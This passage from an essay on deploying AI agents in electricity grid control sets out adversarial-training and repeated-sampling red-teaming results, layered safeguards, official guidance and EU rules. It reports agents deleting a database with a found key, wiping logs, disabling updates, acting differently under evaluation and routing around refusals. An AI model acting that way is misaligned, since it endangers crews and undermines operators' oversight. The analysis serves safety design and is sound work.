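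One language model wrote the sentences, and a second, the classifier, estimated the chance that each one introduced an injury. The researchers blocked any sentence the classifier rated above about 0.2 per cent. This threshold also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but people who compared the remaining sentences with unfiltered ones thought the two sets were about equally good.

Contractors then looked for injurious sentences that the classifier would miss, at first unaided and later with a tool that suggested wording changes. The researchers also used another language model to paraphrase the contractors' early successes. After each round, they trained the classifier on the sentences it had missed.

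The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But in a random sample of about 100,000 story excerpts, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones. With so few misses, the sample could not have revealed a modest improvement. Two misses in 100,000 excerpts is also a rate of one in 50,000, which is far from the reliability a grid company would want.

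Four months after the paper, Ziegler published a more cautious account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but had fallen well short. Training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated blatant failures. In about 40 minutes, a team member constructed an example in which a character dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of injury. Ziegler wrote that the team's original announcement had been too positive.

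He also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more robust in general. If so, the doubled search time would mean little against an attacker with a different style. He did not think the project had shown that adversarial training can't work, because the team had used small models and updated the classifier too rarely. Most of the contractors' examples were also borderline, so the classifier trained on few of the worst failures.

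Ziegler's account is also relevant to the dispute about glitches. The classifier could fail by not understanding that someone had been hurt, which he considered a capability failure that larger models would make less often. The catastrophes that worried his team most, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in, require skill. A system can avoid causing them by not acting, which he thought should be comparatively easy to learn. That is a good reason for Redwood to study skilled failures. But a grid agent that energises the wrong line because it misunderstood a work order has failed in the same way as the classifier, and this kind of failure endangers the crew as much as a skilled one would.

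### Robustness in 2026

Newer models are much more capable than Redwood's, but recent evidence suggests that even models that usually behave well still fail on rare occasions. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models trained to refuse them. When each model answered once, using its most likely words, four of the five gave a harmful answer to fewer than 2 per cent of the requests. The researchers then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests, up from 1.6 per cent when it answered once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3 per cent to 18 per cent.

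Some of this increase may come from errors by the program that judged the answers. If it mislabelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63 per cent of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Even so, the results show that one answer per request is a very poor test for rare failures and can rank models in the wrong order.

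The models were also sensitive to wording. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Some versions were many orders of magnitude more likely than the original to get a harmful answer. For one request, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lowest estimates are very uncertain, but even a thousandfold error would leave a large difference.

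None of the five models is close to the best commercial ones, so these rates may not apply to the grid agent. But the general pattern probably extends beyond small models. Jones and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic's models could still give harmful answers to queries they usually refused if someone repeated the queries often enough.

These experiments were about harmful requests, and switching errors may not follow the same pattern. But if they do, the grid company can't rely on testing each kind of work order in one standard wording. Two dispatchers may describe the same job differently, and the agent could be far more likely to make a fatal mistake with one description than with the other.

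## Choosing between lower stakes and higher reliability

The grid company can reduce the risk from its agent in two ways. It can make disastrous commands rarer, such as by buying a better model or using adversarial training to fix the agent's worst failures. Or it can change the control room so that a bad command does less damage. The two are interchangeable for average losses. If the agent causes one $10 million accident a year, halving either the number of accidents or the cost of each saves the company $5 million a year on average.

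The two options differ in how much the company can prove. It would need three billion clean trials to show that the agent sends fewer than one disastrous command in a billion. It would need only 3,000 clean tests, which a technician could automate on a workbench, to show that a relay fails to block a dangerous command less than one time in 1,000. The relay also stays the same when the supplier replaces the model, and finding an input that fools the agent does not help an attacker weaken the relay. FAR AI's interest in designs that tolerate exploitable models rests on similar reasoning.

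The company still needs reliability, though. It can't remove some stakes, because somebody eventually has to energise the line. Barriers also work badly when the agent errs often. If they blocked 50 commands a day, the staff would soon get used to overriding them.

### Seven ways to lower the stakes

A safeguard can reduce the damage per decision (Christiano's ρ), the time to correction (his k), or the number of systems one fault affects.

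| Measure | Mainly reduces | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Damage per decision | Staff time, and jobs that stall for lack of access | Access widens over time, or the agent finds another key |
| Delay before irreversible actions | Time to correction, by leaving time to cancel | Slower work | Nobody looks during the delay |
| Recoverable deletion | Damage per decision | Storage, and possible conflict with duties to erase personal data | It may not cover overwriting |
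| Backups the agent cannot reach | Damage per decision | Storage and practice at restoring | Copies turn out to be incomplete or out of date |
| Staged rollout | Number of systems exposed | Slower updates, including urgent ones | The fault stays hidden until every system has it |
| Physical interlocks | Damage per decision | Equipment, maintenance and the occasional blocked command that was needed | Somebody bypasses one and forgets to restore it |
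| Human confirmation | Damage per decision | Staff time | People approve out of habit |

Permissions tend to fail gradually. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners, describes an agent that installs software updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Similarly, a contractor with no authority over a substation might get the grid agent to operate it just by writing a work order. The control system should therefore check the requester's rights as well as the agent's, and it should do so for every command. The Directorate warns that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision if the system checks permissions only at start-up.

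A delay helps only if someone learns of the pending action in time to stop it. An hour's hold on deletions might have saved PocketOS's database if a message had told somebody that a deletion was pending. The grid company could wait five minutes before carrying out each command to energise a line, while the crew's phones sound an alert. It should not delay commands that disconnect faulty equipment, because the delay itself could do damage.

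Recoverable deletion and separate backups protect data well, but they don't prevent disruption while the data is being restored. PocketOS's customers had a bad weekend even though the data was recovered. The company should also practise restoring its backups, or it may discover that they don't work on the day it needs them.

Staged rollout works best for faults that show up quickly, as CrowdStrike's did. A broken alarm script might run at every substation for months without anyone noticing, so engineers should set off a test alarm at each stage instead of just waiting for complaints.

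Physical interlocks can be very simple. A synchronism-check relay compares the voltages on the two sides of a breaker and prevents it from closing unless they match closely enough. This would stop the agent from connecting a generator out of step. The relay doesn't use the work order or the network diagram, so an error in either doesn't affect it. However, it protects against only that hazard.

Human confirmation is the most expensive measure if the company applies it to every command. At three minutes each, checking 10,000 commands a day would take 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. It might also work poorly, because if one command in 100,000 is both wrong and destructive, as in the earlier example, the dispatchers would see one every ten days among 100,000 routine requests. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval where an error would be costly or hard to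 reverse, and wants designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. If 2 per cent of commands qualify, the checking takes ten hours a day. The dispatcher should also see the live readings, because a mistake in the agent's summary can't be caught from the summary alone.

### Why the cause of a failure matters

Simple barriers work very well against slips if they are independent, because an agent that slips is not looking for gaps in them. If the agent confuses two lines and a relay blocks the command, the accident ends there. If three independent barriers each miss one dangerous slip in 100, only one in a million gets past all three.

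This multiplication doesn't hold for a system pursuing a goal, because such a system may try something else after a refusal, or act when a barrier is out of service. The one-in-100 figures describe how often the barriers miss random errors, so they are little help in estimating how often someone or something could get round them on purpose.

The system doesn't need to be hostile for this to happen. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates to avoid restarts. In August, the agency (2026) added that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries increase the risk of unsafe actions. The PocketOS agent was only doing a routine task when it found another key.

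The grid company can check what its agent does after a refusal. Ideally, the agent stops and reports the problem. If it looks for a way around the refusal instead, the company should not rely on the barriers' measured miss rates. But a good result is only weak evidence against deliberate misbehaviour, because agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, as the same agencies warn.

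The dispute about glitches affects which safety measures people choose. Someone who believes that only sustained goal pursuit is dangerous might spend the whole safety budget searching for hidden goals and leave out a cheap relay that would have saved a crew. If they worry only about slips, they might install the relay and wrongly conclude that the agent is safe even if it has harmful goals, because passing a test of barriers against accidental commands is evidence only about accidents.

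### Official guidance for industrial control

*Operational technology* means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as breakers, pumps and valves. The main official advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart led the work, and nine agencies from seven countries signed it in December 2025.

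They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. The grid agent, as first described, violates this advice thousands of times a day.

CISA and its partners use a standard model that runs from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They say predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, while language models typically work at the business levels, possibly on data exported from the control network. The agencies prefer designs that push data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access back in. A fault in the AI system could not then reach the breakers directly.

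They also want operators to test AI away from live equipment first, set thresholds for switching back to conventional automation or manual control, and plan for the AI system's failure. Manual control requires people who can still do the work. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills, and that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. This weakens the case for relying on human oversight alone, since the dispatcher who is supposed to catch the agent's errors may be tired and out of practice.

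The Australian-led guidance of May 2026 covers AI agents in general and is stricter. It recommends using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and access.

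In their May recommendations, the agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. But agents that share a model or an outdated diagram are prone to making the same mistake, so the company would do better to use a check that works differently.

Both documents are advisory. CISA states explicitly that following its guidance is voluntary.

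### What the EU will require

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the rules for high-risk systems include requirements for risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, quality management and conformity assessment.

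None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives stand-alone systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI covered through EU product-safety law, for example as a safety component of a regulated product, until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

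There is also a grace period for a supplier that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline. It can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties until the design changes significantly. A grid company could install an agent in November 2027 and run it for years outside these rules. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as a significant change, so the exemption may not last long for agents whose suppliers update them often. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

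The amended Act excludes AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience where safety is not involved. But a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The original grid agent, which can energise a line while a crew is working on it, seems to meet that test. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as McCann FitzGerald summarise them, the agent falls within this category only if the company operating it is also a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive.

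The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that refers to those draft guidelines, suggest that lowering the stakes can also reduce the legal burden. A tool that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk because the core safety functions are separate from it. But this classification isn't a reliable measure of danger. The Commission also excludes from the high-risk category a tool that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, even though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt supply. Its reason is that the tool has no direct link to the harm, but blackouts often spread through indirect links.

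### Pressure to raise the stakes again

A company that designs a low-stakes system may not keep the stakes low. The essay *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that most existential risk is "structural", meaning that it comes from incentives more than from bad luck or bad people. Competition leads teams to talk themselves into cutting corners. The essay predicts that negligent deployment will be the default for any technology that can seriously harm outsiders, unless regulation prevents it.

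The argument also applies to smaller disasters. Safeguards cost money every day, but the accidents they prevent are invisible. Suppose an agent that acts without human approval has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. It still has about a 66 per cent chance of going ten years without one. By then, a manager who wants to restore the approvals will seem to be asking for money to prevent something that has never happened.

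A regional grid is usually a monopoly, so the company that runs it may not have competitors. Its suppliers do, however, and an agent that works unattended is easier to sell than one that needs many dispatchers. Pressure to cut costs can have the same effect as competition.

People usually reply that liability and insurance discourage companies from removing safeguards. Suppose reviewing every command takes 500 hours a day at $60 an hour, or about $11 million a year. If removing the reviews creates a 4 per cent annual chance of a $2 billion loss, the expected loss is $80 million a year. A company that had to pay for the whole loss would keep the reviews or find a cheaper safeguard that worked as well. An insurer could make the risk visible every year by charging lower premiums to companies with interlocks and tested backups.

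This reply is weakest for the largest losses. If a law or contract capped the company's liability at $200 million, its expected cost would fall to $8 million, which is less than the reviews cost. Even without a cap, a company can't pay out more than it has. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, since nobody has counted how many agent runs end without an accident. If 100 grid companies used the same agent, one common-mode failure could produce 100 claims at once, and an insurer might refuse to cover that risk.

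Liability should therefore restrain companies fairly well where the harm is modest and easy to trace. For losses that would bankrupt the company responsible, regulators probably have to require the safeguards directly.

### The grid agent redesigned

The company can keep most of the agent's usefulness with these changes:

- It splits the agent in two. The one that writes code has no connection to the live controls, and the one that sends commands can't change any code.
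- Each work order comes with a credential that works only for the breakers named in the order and expires when the job closes.
- Crews put their own padlocks on the switches that isolate their line, and synchronism-check relays guard the generators.
- A small conventional program refuses any command that would leave the grid unable to survive its next loss. It uses direct measurements and a network model that engineers maintain separately.
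- A dispatcher confirms the riskiest 2 per cent of commands.
- New scripts run at one substation first, and the agent can't touch the alarm scripts.
- Any unexpected loss of supply pauses the agent. Dispatchers then switch by hand, which they practise every month.

The loss calculation assumes that the region has 100 substations, each serving 40,000 people. It also assumes that when the barriers work, one command or new script can at most cut off one substation for two hours, at a cost of $25 per person, or $1 million in total. The pause takes a minute to take effect, and the agent sends about seven more commands in that time. In the worst case, all eight commands cause separate outages, and the costs add up.

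The earlier figures for the chance of a disaster still apply. One command in 100,000 is wrong and destructive, and the original automatic check misses one in 100 of those. The new barriers together miss one in 1,000 of the commands that get past the check, and their failures are independent of the check's.

| | Original agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single command, if the new barriers work | $2 billion | $1 million |
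| Largest loss before the agent stops, if they work | At least $2 billion | $8 million |
| Average time between disasters | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| Chance of a disaster within 20 years | 99.9% | 0.7% |

The agent is no more reliable than before and a $2 billion loss is still possible, but that loss would now require both a wrong command that gets past the check and a failure of the new barriers.

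The most doubtful assumption is that the failures are independent. If engineers copied the separate network model from the agent's outdated diagram, the refusal program would accept the mistakes that the diagram caused. Only the padlocks, relays and dispatcher could then stop those mistakes, and none of them covers every dangerous command. The table also leaves out attackers and any agent that tries to defeat the barriers, because the one-in-1,000 figure describes accidental commands.

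Even the redesigned agent goes further than the official advice, because operating breakers is not a low-risk task. A more cautious company would let the agent draft the switching sequence for each work order and have a dispatcher check and send it. At half an hour per order, 50 orders a day would take 25 hours of staff time, compared with ten for the redesigned agent and 500 for approving every command separately.
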